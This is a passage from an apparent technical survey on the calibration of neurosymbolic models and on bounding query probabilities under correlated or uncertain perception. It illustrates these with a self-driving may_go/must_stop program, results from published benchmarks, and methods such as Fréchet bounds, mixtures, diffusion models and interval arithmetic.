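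Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, extend the additive bound to facts with several values and to imperfect rules. In their system a network recognises attributes, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A circuit, learned from data or built from weighted rules, then gives a probability for each type of sign. They measure errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a yes-or-no fact this is simply $|\hat p - p|$. Their theorem is

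$$\epsilon \le \sum_k \epsilon_k + 2\epsilon_w$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the system's distribution over conclusions and the true one for the same input, and $\epsilon_k$ is the corresponding average for attribute $k$. The last term, $\epsilon_w$, is the distance from the circuit's joint distribution over attributes and conclusions to the true one. If the rules are sound, as they are for digit addition, this term is zero and the attribute errors alone bound the conclusion's error.

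The theorem assumes that the input holds no further information about the conclusion once the attributes are known. The driving program violates this assumption when a cyclist crosses, because its two facts cannot express this. The theorem also assumes that the attributes are independent given the input. Chen, Yu and colleagues call both assumptions mild, which is reasonable for a clear photograph of a traffic sign. But if fog hides a crossing, the image leaves both the light and the pedestrian uncertain. People are more likely to cross when the cars have a red light, so the two attributes are not independent given that image.

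How useful the bound is depends on the task. For attribute networks of this kind, the average distance per attribute was 0.0007 on traffic signs and 0.176 on photographs of celebrities' faces. With four attributes for the signs and five for the faces, the sums are about 0.003 and 0.88. The sum for faces is close to the maximum possible distance of 1, even before adding the circuit's own error.

Calibration errors can't be used as the $\epsilon_k$ in this formula, because each $\epsilon_k$ measures how far a report is from the truth for one input at a time, while calibration only compares averages. In the two-fact example, the calibration errors are zero, but each input determines whether each fact is true, so a report of 0.5 is always off by 0.5. The theorem then gives a bound of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is valid but useless.

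### Calibration in practice and after a shift

Experiments show that a system can have calibrated conclusions and badly calibrated facts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately on MNIST-Half, whose training data contain only some pairs of the digits 0 to 4 and determine only the meaning of 0. It then tested the same networks on digit pairs absent from training. The table gives the ECE for DeepProbLog alone and with BEARS, which averages several networks trained to disagree about the facts.

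| | Sums, familiar pairs | Digits, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs | Digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

On familiar pairs, DeepProbLog's probabilities for the sums were almost exactly right, although it read only about 43% of the digits correctly and was very confident in its misreadings. Testing only the sums on these pairs would not have revealed these errors. On new pairs of the same digits, almost every sum was wrong, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.92 means that the program was nearly certain of its false answers. BEARS reduced the ECE on new pairs by more than half, to 0.39, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee.

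Training on answers helps cause this overconfidence. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) explains why with two binary digits whose XOR is 1. The readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) fit equally well, so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of 0.5. A network that treats the digits as independent can weight these readings equally only by also giving weight to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lowers the probability of the known answer to at most 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network to become certain of one reading, even if that reading is wrong.

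Their own method, NeSyDM, can represent the dependence. On MNIST-Half, its best variant had an ECE for the digits of 0.05 on familiar pairs and 0.11 on new ones. But better calibration of the facts did not make the conclusions reliable. The accuracy of the sums still fell from 99% on familiar pairs to 28% on new ones.

On BDD-OIA's dashcam images, Marconato and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.84 for DeepProbLog's facts and 0.58 with BEARS. For the same two methods and benchmark, van Krieken and colleagues report 0.39 and 0.16. These figures depend on how one groups the facts and defines the error, so a guarantee has to state the measure with the number.

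Networks without a logic program have similar trouble when the data change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error generally grows with the size of the shift, though it grows less in larger models. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a small classifier that judges whether a video-language model has enough evidence to answer. The classifier's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the decision threshold from the original data gave 14% accuracy, while one chosen on the new data gave 87%.

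A change in how often something occurs is enough to break calibration. Suppose the driving network was calibrated on roads where 5% of frames contain a pedestrian, and the car now drives past a school where 20% do. If pedestrians and empty roads look the same in both places, the correction is to multiply the odds of `pedestrian` by the ratio of the new base odds to the old:

$$\frac{0.03}{0.97} \times \frac{0.20/0.80}{0.05/0.95} \approx 0.147$$

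The probability of `pedestrian` rises from 0.03 to 0.128, and that of `may_go` falls from 0.9506 to about 0.85. The image is the same, but the car should no longer accept `may_go` at $\delta = 0.05$.

This correction requires knowing the new base rate, which usually requires labelled data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports a study in which 50 labelled examples from the new data restored most of the lost calibration. That may be enough to repair the probabilities but not to prove that they are accurate. If the car made no errors in 50 accepted frames, the engineer could be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 6%. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, recalibration helped when the base rate had changed but made accuracy slightly worse when it had not.

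### Testing the query itself

Since calibrated facts do not ensure a calibrated conclusion, an engineer has to test the conclusion directly. A logic program can answer many queries, and *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (2020) notes that such systems often have too many possible outputs to calibrate them all. *Calibrated Structured Prediction* (Kuleshov and Liang, 2015) therefore extends calibration to the queries that users may put to a system. For the car, the most important query is `may_go`.

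The test needs frames from the intended roads that were not used in training. For each frame, someone who knows the traffic rules records whether the car may go, without seeing the program's answer or having to label the individual facts. Because this person judges the road rather than the program's facts, the test also catches gaps in the program's rules. For example, a frame with a cyclist counts as an error if the program gives `may_go` a high probability, even when both facts are right.

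If the car uses one fixed threshold, the simplest test is to count the errors among accepted frames. If 59 randomly chosen accepted frames contain no errors, the engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 error-free frames. This test does not rely on calibration, which matters when the threshold may change or when someone wants to read each probability as a risk. To test calibration, the engineer groups the frames by query probability, such as 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 1, and compares the average probability in each group with the share of frames in which the car may go.

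Pooling different conclusions can hide calibration errors. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) gives an example in which a classifier's top answer always has a probability of 0.6. The answer is right 70% of the time for one kind of input and 50% for the other, so the average is 60% and a test of top answers detects no error. Similarly, if `may_go` at 0.95 were right 92% of the time and `must_stop` at 0.95 were right 98% of the time, a test that pooled them equally would show perfect calibration. Each probability would be off by three points, and `may_go`, the conclusion that can hurt someone if it is wrong, would be the overconfident one.

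If the test reveals a gap, the engineer can recalibrate the query probability. Ruchkin and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $c$ and $d$ to labelled data and replaces a probability $q$ with

$$q' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c\,\ell + d)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

They applied this to each monitor and added a weight that penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution. They also fitted a similar formula to both monitors at once, using labels for the combined assumption. Multiplying the two monitors' estimates gave an ECE of 0.087 for the car and 0.109 for the underwater vehicle, and the joint formula lowered these to 0.049 and 0.070. The conservative calibration error fell from about 0.2 to 0.11 for the car and 0.16 for the underwater vehicle, so confidence in some ranges was still well above the true frequency.

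Recalibrating each query separately can make the probabilities incoherent, so that `may_go` and `must_stop` no longer add up to 1. For the driving program, the engineer can avoid this by recalibrating only `may_go` and subtracting the result from 1 to get `must_stop`. A recalibration also applies only to the rules it was fitted under. The ambulance rules change how `may_go` depends on the facts, so the engineer has to collect new labels and repeat the test, even if the network is unchanged.

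## Perception errors that are not independent

When the program multiplies 0.98 by 0.97 to get the probability of `may_go`, it assumes that the two facts are independent given the image, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. But perception errors often occur together because they share a cause. Fog, glare or dirt on the lens can hide the light and the pedestrian at the same time. One network usually computes both probabilities from the same internal features, so an image that it processes badly affects both. Even separate networks may share training data, and if that data contains few night scenes, both will perform badly at night.

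The independence assumption holds when the image determines every fact, because no uncertainty remains. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it fails, in which a self-driving car has a partly blocked view. It also fails in the earlier example of a crossing hidden by fog.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

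How much harm this does depends on the formula. The Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible probabilities when nothing is known about how the events are related. For events with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Bigr) \le P(\text{all occur}) \le \min_i p_i$$
$$\max_i p_i \le P(\text{at least one occurs}) \le \min\Bigl(1,\; \sum_i p_i\Bigr)$$

*Probabilistic Agent Programs* credits George Boole (1854) with the rule for bounding the probability that two events both occur. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that the bounds also hold for conditional events, such as "a pedestrian is present, given this image".

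In the example frame, `red_light` has probability 0.02 and `pedestrian` has 0.03. The probability of at least one hazard therefore lies between 0.03, when every red light comes with a pedestrian, and 0.05, when the two never occur together. Assuming independence gives 0.0494, which is almost at the top of this range. For two facts, this assumption can understate the probability that at least one is true by at most the product of their probabilities, which is 0.0006 here.

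Suppose the car has a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner), and the program infers `pedestrian` if either detects one. Each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians. The program misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do, which has a probability of 0.0001 if their errors are independent. But if the same pedestrians are hard for both sensors to detect, the probability can be as high as 0.01. Adding a third sensor with the same miss rate would lower the probability to 0.000001 if all three sensors' errors were independent, but it could still be as high as 0.01 if they were not.

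*On A Theory of Probabilistic Deductive Databases* distinguishes several assumptions about how two events overlap. The table applies them to both examples and adds a row for a correlation of 0.1.

| Assumption about the two events | Both sensors miss | Red light or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 | 0.0494 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0470 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.01 | 0.03 |
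| Least possible overlap | 0 | 0.05 |
| Nothing known | 0 to 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The correlation row uses a formula that Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, combine with the Fréchet bounds:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two events. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a double miss eleven times as likely as under independence. The formula can also give impossible results, because two events with given probabilities can't have every correlation from −1 to 1. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a correlation of −1, it gives a joint probability of −0.123. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues therefore replace any value outside the Fréchet bounds with the nearest bound. Their method also accepts a range of correlations, so if an engineer knows only that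 $\rho$ lies between 0 and 0.1, the probability of a double miss lies between 0.0001 and 0.0011.

Assuming independence can also make a claim seem better tested than it is. An engineer can show with 95% confidence that a sensor misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians by testing it on 299 pedestrian frames without a miss. Multiplying the 1% bounds for two such sensors gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but confirming that rate directly takes about 30,000 pedestrian frames with none missed by both sensors.

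For larger formulas, applying the bounds one "and" or "or" at a time can give a wider range than necessary. If `pedestrian` has probability 0.5, this method allows "`pedestrian` and not `pedestrian`" a probability of up to 0.5, although it can never be true. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints, gives the exact range. The unknowns are the weights of the possible worlds. They must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the weights of the worlds containing each fact must add up to that fact's probability. The query probability is a sum of some of these weights, so a solver can minimise and maximise it.

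*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies the same idea to numerical risk models. In the paper's example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of outcomes. The drawback for a logic program is that $n$ facts give $2^n$ unknown weights.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Programs* notes that most earlier research on probabilistic logic programming made no assumptions about how events were related, including independence. Praline, a language described in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025), lets users declare which input facts are correlated and supply only some of the conditional probabilities. Several distributions may then fit the same program, whereas an ordinary probabilistic Datalog program defines exactly one.

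### The dispute over training

Researchers disagree about whether the independence assumption also damages training. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that it pushes networks towards overconfidence, as in the earlier XOR example. In the driving program, suppose a training frame is labelled `must_stop` and, judging from the image, the only hazard is equally likely to be a red light or a pedestrian. A network that gives each fact an independent probability of 0.5 gives `must_stop` a probability of only $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. To raise this to 1, it must become certain of at least one hazard. A network that can represent dependence could give "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, which gives `must_stop` a probability of 1.

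They prove three general results about the loss $-\log P(q)$ for a single input:

- Independent probabilities give the answer a probability of 1 if and only if the facts with probability exactly 0 or 1 are enough to imply it, whatever the other facts are.
- The loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minimum above the lowest value, only when the answer fixes some facts and leaves the others free. The answer `may_go` meets this condition because it requires both hazards to be false, but `must_stop` does not.
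- The best solutions can be disconnected. In digit addition, the readings 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 both give 8, but a network can't move gradually from one to the other without first raising the loss.

The last two results concern the loss as a function of the fact probabilities, not of the network's parameters, which training adjusts. The loss is always convex over all joint distributions.

Karlsson Faronius, Zuidberg dos Martires and De Raedt reply in *Independence is not the issue* that the bias comes from determinism, by which they mean that the rules fix the answer with certainty once the facts are known. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. When they let the prediction for green depend on the prediction for red, the network still became certain of one outcome. When they kept independence but made the constraint false in 60% of cases, the network did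 not become certain. These experiments on one small example do not refute the theorems, which do not state that a dependent model avoids overconfidence. The 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues also reports that networks able to represent any joint distribution drifted towards certainty on this example.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, instead attribute the problem to missing negative examples. They represented each lamp by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained two independent networks on 3,200 examples, including negative examples with both lamps on. Each example was labelled only with whether the constraint held. The networks learned to recognise all four combinations. When trained without the negative examples, the networks classified both lamps as off in every image, even when both were on.

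A single network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse, although it can represent dependence. It gave most of the probability to one of the three permitted combinations for every permitted input. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires explain this with a theorem by Zsolt Zombori and co-authors, which shows that when several outputs are acceptable, each training step increases the lead of whichever is already most probable. The proof covers only a network with a single linear layer, but experiments show the same effect in deeper ones.

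In their 2025 paper on shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic-light task has no reasoning shortcuts, so the correct answers leave no uncertainty about the digits. The constraint fails only when both lamps are on, so a failure means that both digits are 1s. Once the network recognises 1s, it can work out the 0s from the other examples. They therefore tested XOR, where swapping 0 and 1 leaves every answer correct. All 20 independent networks learned to give the right answers, but 11 learned the swapped digits. Both XOR answers occurred in training, so a lack of negative examples cannot explain this result.

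They also prove when an independent network can spread its probability over several readings that fit the answers. For each true list of facts, these readings must agree on some facts, include every combination of the others, and all lead to the right answer. In a frame with only a red light, a network could give `red_light` probability 1 and `pedestrian` a probability between 0 and 1, because both readings lead to `must_stop`. But it could not divide its probability between "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian", because independence would also give some probability to an empty road. The theorem holds for any function of the image that the network might compute, so a larger network has the same limit.

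Marra and colleagues argue that independence is a modelling choice. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can make the resulting facts dependent by giving them a shared cause. They add that the results on shortcuts still apply when the facts come from separate, independent predictions. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that extra random facts can represent the missing dependence, but note that standard benchmarks use fixed programs without these facts.

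### Where the results are compatible

If the answers and images determine every fact, a network that treats the facts as independent can become certain and correct, as it does on the traffic-light task. If the answers allow several readings, such a network usually can't represent the uncertainty between them. A network that can represent dependence between facts may still fail to learn it.

Experiments in the same 2025 paper by van Krieken and colleagues support the last point. They compared three kinds of network: one that predicts each fact independently, one that has an output for each combination of facts, and one that predicts the facts in sequence, each given the previous ones. The networks were trained with either the usual loss or an "even" loss, which rewards equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the answer. Every model in the table below got more than 99.7% of the answers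 right on both tasks. The last two columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) of the facts.

| Network and loss | Facts right, traffic light | ECE, traffic light | ECE, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual | 99.87% | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| One output per combination, usual | 69.32% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| One output per combination, even | 75.73% | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| Facts in sequence, usual | 99.91% | 0.001 | 0.55 |
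| Facts in sequence, even | 88.83% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With the usual loss, the sequential network was as overconfident on XOR as the independent one. The even loss corrected most of this overconfidence, but it made the network less accurate on the traffic light, where there was no ambiguity to represent. The even loss did not work for the independent network, which got only about half of the XOR answers right with it.

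The independence assumption therefore plays some part in the bias, but removing it does not necessarily cure it. This dispute concerns networks trained on final answers. Training on labelled facts avoids most of the ambiguity, but when the program runs it still multiplies probabilities as if the sensors' errors were independent, and the same fog can make both sensors fail.

### Adding the shared cause to the program

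The most direct remedy is to add the shared cause as a fact. Suppose fog affects 1% of the frames that contain a pedestrian. Each sensor misses half of the pedestrians in fog and 0.5% of them in clear weather:

```
0.01  :: fog
0.5   :: camera_misses if fog
0.005 :: camera_misses if not fog
0.5   :: lidar_misses if fog
0.005 :: lidar_misses if not fog
both_miss if camera_misses and lidar_misses
```

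A number in front of a rule is the probability that the rule applies, and each rule gets its own independent coin toss. The distribution semantics therefore works as before. The overall miss rate of each sensor is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.005 = 0.00995$$

or almost exactly 1%. To find the probability of a double miss, the program calculates it separately with and without fog and adds the results:

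$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.0025$$

This is 25 times the figure under independence, although each sensor's miss rate is unchanged. The program can also adjust to the weather if a network supplies the probability of `fog`. When that probability is 0.9, the probability of a double miss rises to about 0.225.

This approach takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but someone has to identify the causes and measure the miss rates under each. If fog affects 1% of frames, collecting 300 foggy frames with pedestrians requires about 30,000 frames with pedestrians. The result is still too low if the program omits a cause. If mud also covered both sensors in one frame in a thousand, the true probability of a double miss would be about 0.0035.

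### Mixtures and other joint models

A mixture learns the shared cause instead of having someone name it. It combines several independent distributions, each with its own weight:

$$p(S \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, p_k(S \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of true facts, $x$ is the image, $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, and each $p_k$ treats the facts as independent. For the frame with one unidentified hazard, two components could each have weight 0.5, with one assigning probability 1 to a red light and 0 to a pedestrian, and the other doing the reverse. Each fact then has probability 0.5, and `must_stop` has probability 1. The program can evaluate its circuit once per component and average the results, so the computation grows in proportion to $K$. BEARS, which averages several networks trained to disagree, is a mixture of this kind.

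The 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues proves that a mixture of two components is enough to connect the best solutions to one another. Covering all the readings that fit an answer can take many more components, and in general the number grows exponentially with the number of facts. For an XOR of seven bits, 64 readings fit each answer, and the mixture needs a separate component for each reading.

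A sequential network represents dependence by predicting facts one at a time, each given the earlier ones. Suppose it gives `red_light` a probability of 0.02, and `pedestrian` a probability of 0.6 with a red light and 0.018 without one. The probability of `may_go` is then $0.98 \times 0.982 \approx 0.962$, compared with 0.9506 under independence, although the overall probability of `pedestrian` is still about 0.03. Exact query probabilities are hard to compute for many facts because the network may need a separate prediction for every combination of earlier facts. The twenty-first yes-or-no fact alone has $2^{20}$, or about a million, such combinations.

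Other models represent the dependence in a structure that is easier to calculate with. Marra and colleagues list graphical models, which connect facts that directly affect one another, and Markov logic, which attaches weights to logical formulas. Probabilistic circuits extend mixtures by sharing parts between components. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that to combine a probabilistic circuit exactly with a program, an engineer has to compile the rules into a second circuit with a compatible structure. This becomes difficult for large programs.

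### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

NeSyDM, the neurosymbolic diffusion model of van Krieken and colleagues, represents dependence between facts by revealing them gradually. All facts start hidden. At each step, the network uses the image and the facts revealed so far to predict each hidden fact independently of the other hidden facts, and some of these predictions are revealed. Because later predictions depend on the facts already revealed, the complete list can contain dependent facts. In the frame with one unidentified hazard, the model might first reveal `red_light` as true or false with equal probability. If it is false, the network can give `pedestrian` a probability of 1.

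During training, the model receives an image and the correct answer but not the facts. It samples a list of facts that fits the answer, at least approximately, and hides some of them. The loss falls when the network restores the hidden facts and when it gives the program a high probability of reaching the correct answer. A third term encourages the model to spread its probability over different lists.

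To make a prediction, the model samples several complete lists, runs the program on each, and returns the most common answer. The table compares it with DeepProbLog and BEARS on MNIST-EvenOdd, where many readings of the digits fit the sums, and on BDD-OIA's dashcam images.

| Measure | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with BEARS | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, sums right | 70.8% | 92.0% | 98.3% |
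| EvenOdd, digits right | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20.3% |
| EvenOdd, ECE of digits | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BDD-OIA, F1 for actions | 63.7% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| BDD-OIA, F1 for facts | 10.4% | 19.3% | 18.5% |
| BDD-OIA, ECE of facts | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

On EvenOdd, NeSyDM still misread about four digits in five, but its probabilities reflected how unreliable its readings were. It got almost every sum wrong on new combinations of digits. On the driving images, it predicted the car's permitted actions slightly better than BEARS but the facts slightly less well. DeepProbLog scored highest on actions.

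NeSyDM also works on large problems. In one test, a network estimated the difficulty of crossing each cell of a 30 × 30 map, and a standard algorithm then found the easiest path. NeSyDM found a correct path in 97.4% of cases, compared with 80.9% for the best competing method that predicted the same difficulty categories but assumed independence. Training at this scale requires either a manageable circuit for the rules or an answer that splits into parts, such as the cells of a path. The training also uses approximations, and van Krieken and colleagues found that the weights of the loss terms were critical to performance.

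Sampling only estimates the query probability, which is its main drawback for a guarantee. Showing with 95% confidence that the model gives `must_stop` a probability below 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, all of which must lead to `may_go`. If the program has 21 facts and the model reveals them one at a time, each frame needs about 63,000 network evaluations.

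## Computing bounds when the fact probabilities are uncertain

In the example frame the network gives `red_light` a probability of 0.02 and `pedestrian` 0.03. An engineer who has tested the network may know only that the true values lie somewhere near these. Suppose the tests put `red_light` between 0.01 and 0.05 and `pedestrian` between 0.02 and 0.10. The program can then compute a range for `may_go`. Each hazard makes `may_go` less probable, so the lowest value comes from the two upper ends and the highest from the two lower ends:

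$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855 \;\le\; P(\texttt{may\_go}) \;\le\; 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.9702$$

The risk that the car ought to stop could therefore be as high as 14.5%, about three times the 4.94% calculated from the single figures. This calculation still assumes the two hazards are independent. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds widen the range to 0.85 to 0.98.

### Why the extremes lie at the endpoints

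The query probability is linear in each fact's probability, so if the other facts stay fixed, it is highest at one end of that fact's range and lowest at the other. From any combination of values inside the ranges, we can move the fact probabilities one at a time to whichever end does not lower the query probability. The result is at least as high as at the start, so the maximum is reached at a corner, a combination in which every fact probability is at its lower or upper limit. The same argument gives the minimum.

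*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) points out that $n$ facts have $2^n$ corners, and that an exact search has to try them all in the worst case. With 21 facts, that is about two million circuit evaluations per frame. The driving program needs only two, because each hazard can only lower the probability of `may_go`. In a larger program, an engineer can fix every fact whose probability always moves the conclusion's probability in the same direction, and search only the corners of the rest. In an XOR, raising a fact's probability can raise or lower the conclusion's probability, depending on the values of the other facts.

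Manginas and colleagues also show that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard when starting from the logical formula. The NP part is a search through the corners, and the #P part is the weighted model count that each corner requires. Compiling the formula into a circuit moves the counting problem to a single step beforehand, but every frame still requires an NP-hard search.

The endpoint rule also requires that each probability can vary separately. In the driving example from the same paper, one network reports red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The probability that the choice obeys the rules is

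$$P = p(\text{brake}) + p(\text{accelerate}) \times (1 - p(\text{red light})) \times (1 - p(\text{car in front}))$$

Suppose the probability of braking lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the probability of accelerating lies between 0.1 and 0.4. A search that treats these as separate ranges will try 0.9 together with 0.4, although the two probabilities must add to 1. On an empty road this gives a "probability" of 1.3. The resulting range is still safe, because it contains every possible value, but it is too wide.

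A different problem arises when two facts depend on the same unknown. If two independent facts share an unknown probability $\theta$ between 0.2 and 0.8, exactly one of them is true with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. This is 0.32 at both ends of the range but 0.5 in the middle, so checking only the endpoints misses the maximum. Giving each fact its own unknown yields a range from 0.32 to 0.68, which is again safe but too wide.

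### Faster methods and their errors

Interval arithmetic avoids the search by sending ranges through the circuit. At each addition it adds the lower limits together and the upper limits together, and at each multiplication it multiplies them in the same way. One pass gives a range that always contains the exact one. For `may_go` the two ranges are identical, because each fact occurs only once in the circuit. The circuit for `must_stop` contains `red_light` twice, and interval arithmetic gives 0.029 to 0.149 where the exact range is 0.0298 to 0.145.

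The loss can be much worse. Let `a` have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and let `b` have exactly 0.5. The probability that exactly one of them is true is

$$p_a \times 0.5 + (1-p_a) \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

whatever the value of $p_a$. Interval arithmetic gives each product the range 0.2 to 0.3 and adds them to get 0.4 to 0.6. It has lost the information that $p_a$ and $1-p_a$ move in opposite directions.

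*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a program that pays 10 for green, −10 for blue and nothing for red. A fair coin chooses between green and blue, and a second coin of unknown bias may then replace the result with red. Green and blue are equally probable whatever the second coin's bias, so the expected payoff is exactly 0. Interval arithmetic handles each colour separately and returns a range from −5 to 5.

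Their programming language, IMP, compiles a coin of unknown bias in the same way as an ordinary one and leaves its weight open until the program runs. The same compiled circuit then supports three methods:

| Method | Passes through the circuit | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Try every corner | $2^n$ | None |
| Gradient search | A limited number of steps | Range too narrow |
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | Range too wide |

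Gradient search repeatedly adjusts the unknown probabilities in the direction that raises or lowers the result. It can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so it cannot guarantee a bound by itself. One of the paper's examples shows why gradient search results need checking. A robot crosses a road in two moves and scores 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for stopping in the middle. In each move it goes forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and if it doesn't, it goes back with a probability of at most 0.2. The paper reports a worst expected score of 4.5 from gradient search. Evaluating the program as printed at every combination of the highest and lowest probabilities gives a worst score of −2.5, when the robot goes forward with probability 0.5 both times and never goes back.

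### What the input ranges must satisfy

A method whose output range is exact or too wide guarantees only that this range follows from the input ranges. For the output range to contain the true frequency of `may_go`, the input ranges must all contain the true frequencies of their facts at the same time. These are the frequencies among frames with the same list of network reports. The facts must also be independent among those frames, and the rules must be sound.

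A confidence interval can meet the first condition at a stated rate. Suppose an engineer labels 200 randomly chosen frames in which the network's reports were close to 0.02 and 0.03, and finds a pedestrian in 10. The 95% confidence interval for the frequency runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%. The method used to compute it gives an interval that contains the true frequency for at least 95% of such samples.

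The failure rates add up when a conclusion depends on several intervals. With two 95% intervals, the range for `may_go` is guaranteed to hold in at least 90% of samples. With twenty, the same calculation guarantees nothing, because twenty failure rates of 5% add up to 100%. To keep 95% confidence in the conclusion, each of the twenty must have 99.75% confidence, which makes it wider.

### Ranges from limited data

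Some languages accept such intervals directly. In dPASP, a neurosymbolic language based on answer set programming, a programmer can write a credal fact, which has a range in place of a probability:

```
[0.01, 0.05] :: red_light
[0.02, 0.10] :: pedestrian
```

*dPASP* (Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) combines these facts with neural predicates and also computes ranges for conditional queries, such as the probability that there is a pedestrian given that the car must stop. That probability is $p/(r + p - rp)$, where $r$ and $p$ are the probabilities of a red light and a pedestrian. It rises with $p$ and falls with $r$, so its extremes also lie at endpoints. They are 0.02/0.069 ≈ 0.29 and 0.10/0.109 ≈ 0.92. Although the ranges for the facts are fairly narrow, this range is too wide to tell whether a pedestrian is the likely reason the car must stop.

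The 2023 version of dPASP goes through every combination of uncertain facts, which limits it to small programs. Geh and colleagues list training under these semantics as an open problem.

A network can also produce the ranges itself. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes classifiers that predict a lower and an upper probability for each class. These bounds define a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the user treats as possible. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) lists several ways of producing such sets, including ensembles of networks. The ranges summarise what the networks have learned. If every network in an ensemble misses pedestrians at night, they will all output a low probability, and the range will be narrow and wrong. Before using the ranges in a guarantee, an engineer has to check on labelled frames that they contain the true frequencies.

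Second-order probabilities describe uncertainty about a probability with another distribution, usually a Beta distribution. A Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 97 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.017, and roughly represents the evidence from 100 frames, three of which contain a pedestrian. With parameters 300 and 9,700, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.0017. Suppose `red_light` has a mean of 0.02 and is based on as many frames as the pedestrian fact. The standard deviation for `may_go` is then 0.021 with 100 frames per fact and 0.002 with 10,000, but a program that computes only the query probability would return 0.9506, the mean, in both cases.

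In *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) attach these distributions to the leaves of an arithmetic circuit. Earlier methods treated the intermediate results as independent, which causes an error similar to that of interval arithmetic. In the XOR example, the two products vary in opposite directions and their sum does not vary at all, but a method that assumes independence still assigns the sum some uncertainty. Cerutti and colleagues instead track the covariance between results, a measure of how they vary together. They report better uncertainty estimates than rival methods, with only modestly more computation than single probabilities require.

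A Beta distribution gives no hard limits, because it assigns some weight to every range of values between 0 and 1. An engineer can cut off the tails to get a 95% interval, but this interval is a belief that depends on the distribution assumed before seeing the data. It is a guarantee only to the extent that this assumption is right and the labelled frames resemble those on the road.

Belief functions handle evidence that does not distinguish between some of the possibilities. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) gives the example of an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, 10% are blue, and 60% are either blue or yellow. The belief in blue is 0.1, the share of balls that must be blue, and its plausibility is 0.7, the share that could be blue.

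An object detector can produce the same kind of evidence if some of its labels are more general than others. Suppose its test results support a weight of 0.02 for "pedestrian", 0.05 for "pedestrian or animal" and 0.93 for neither. The probability of a pedestrian then lies between 0.02 and 0.07. If `red_light` has probability 0.02, the probability of `may_go` lies between 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 0.911 and 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.960.

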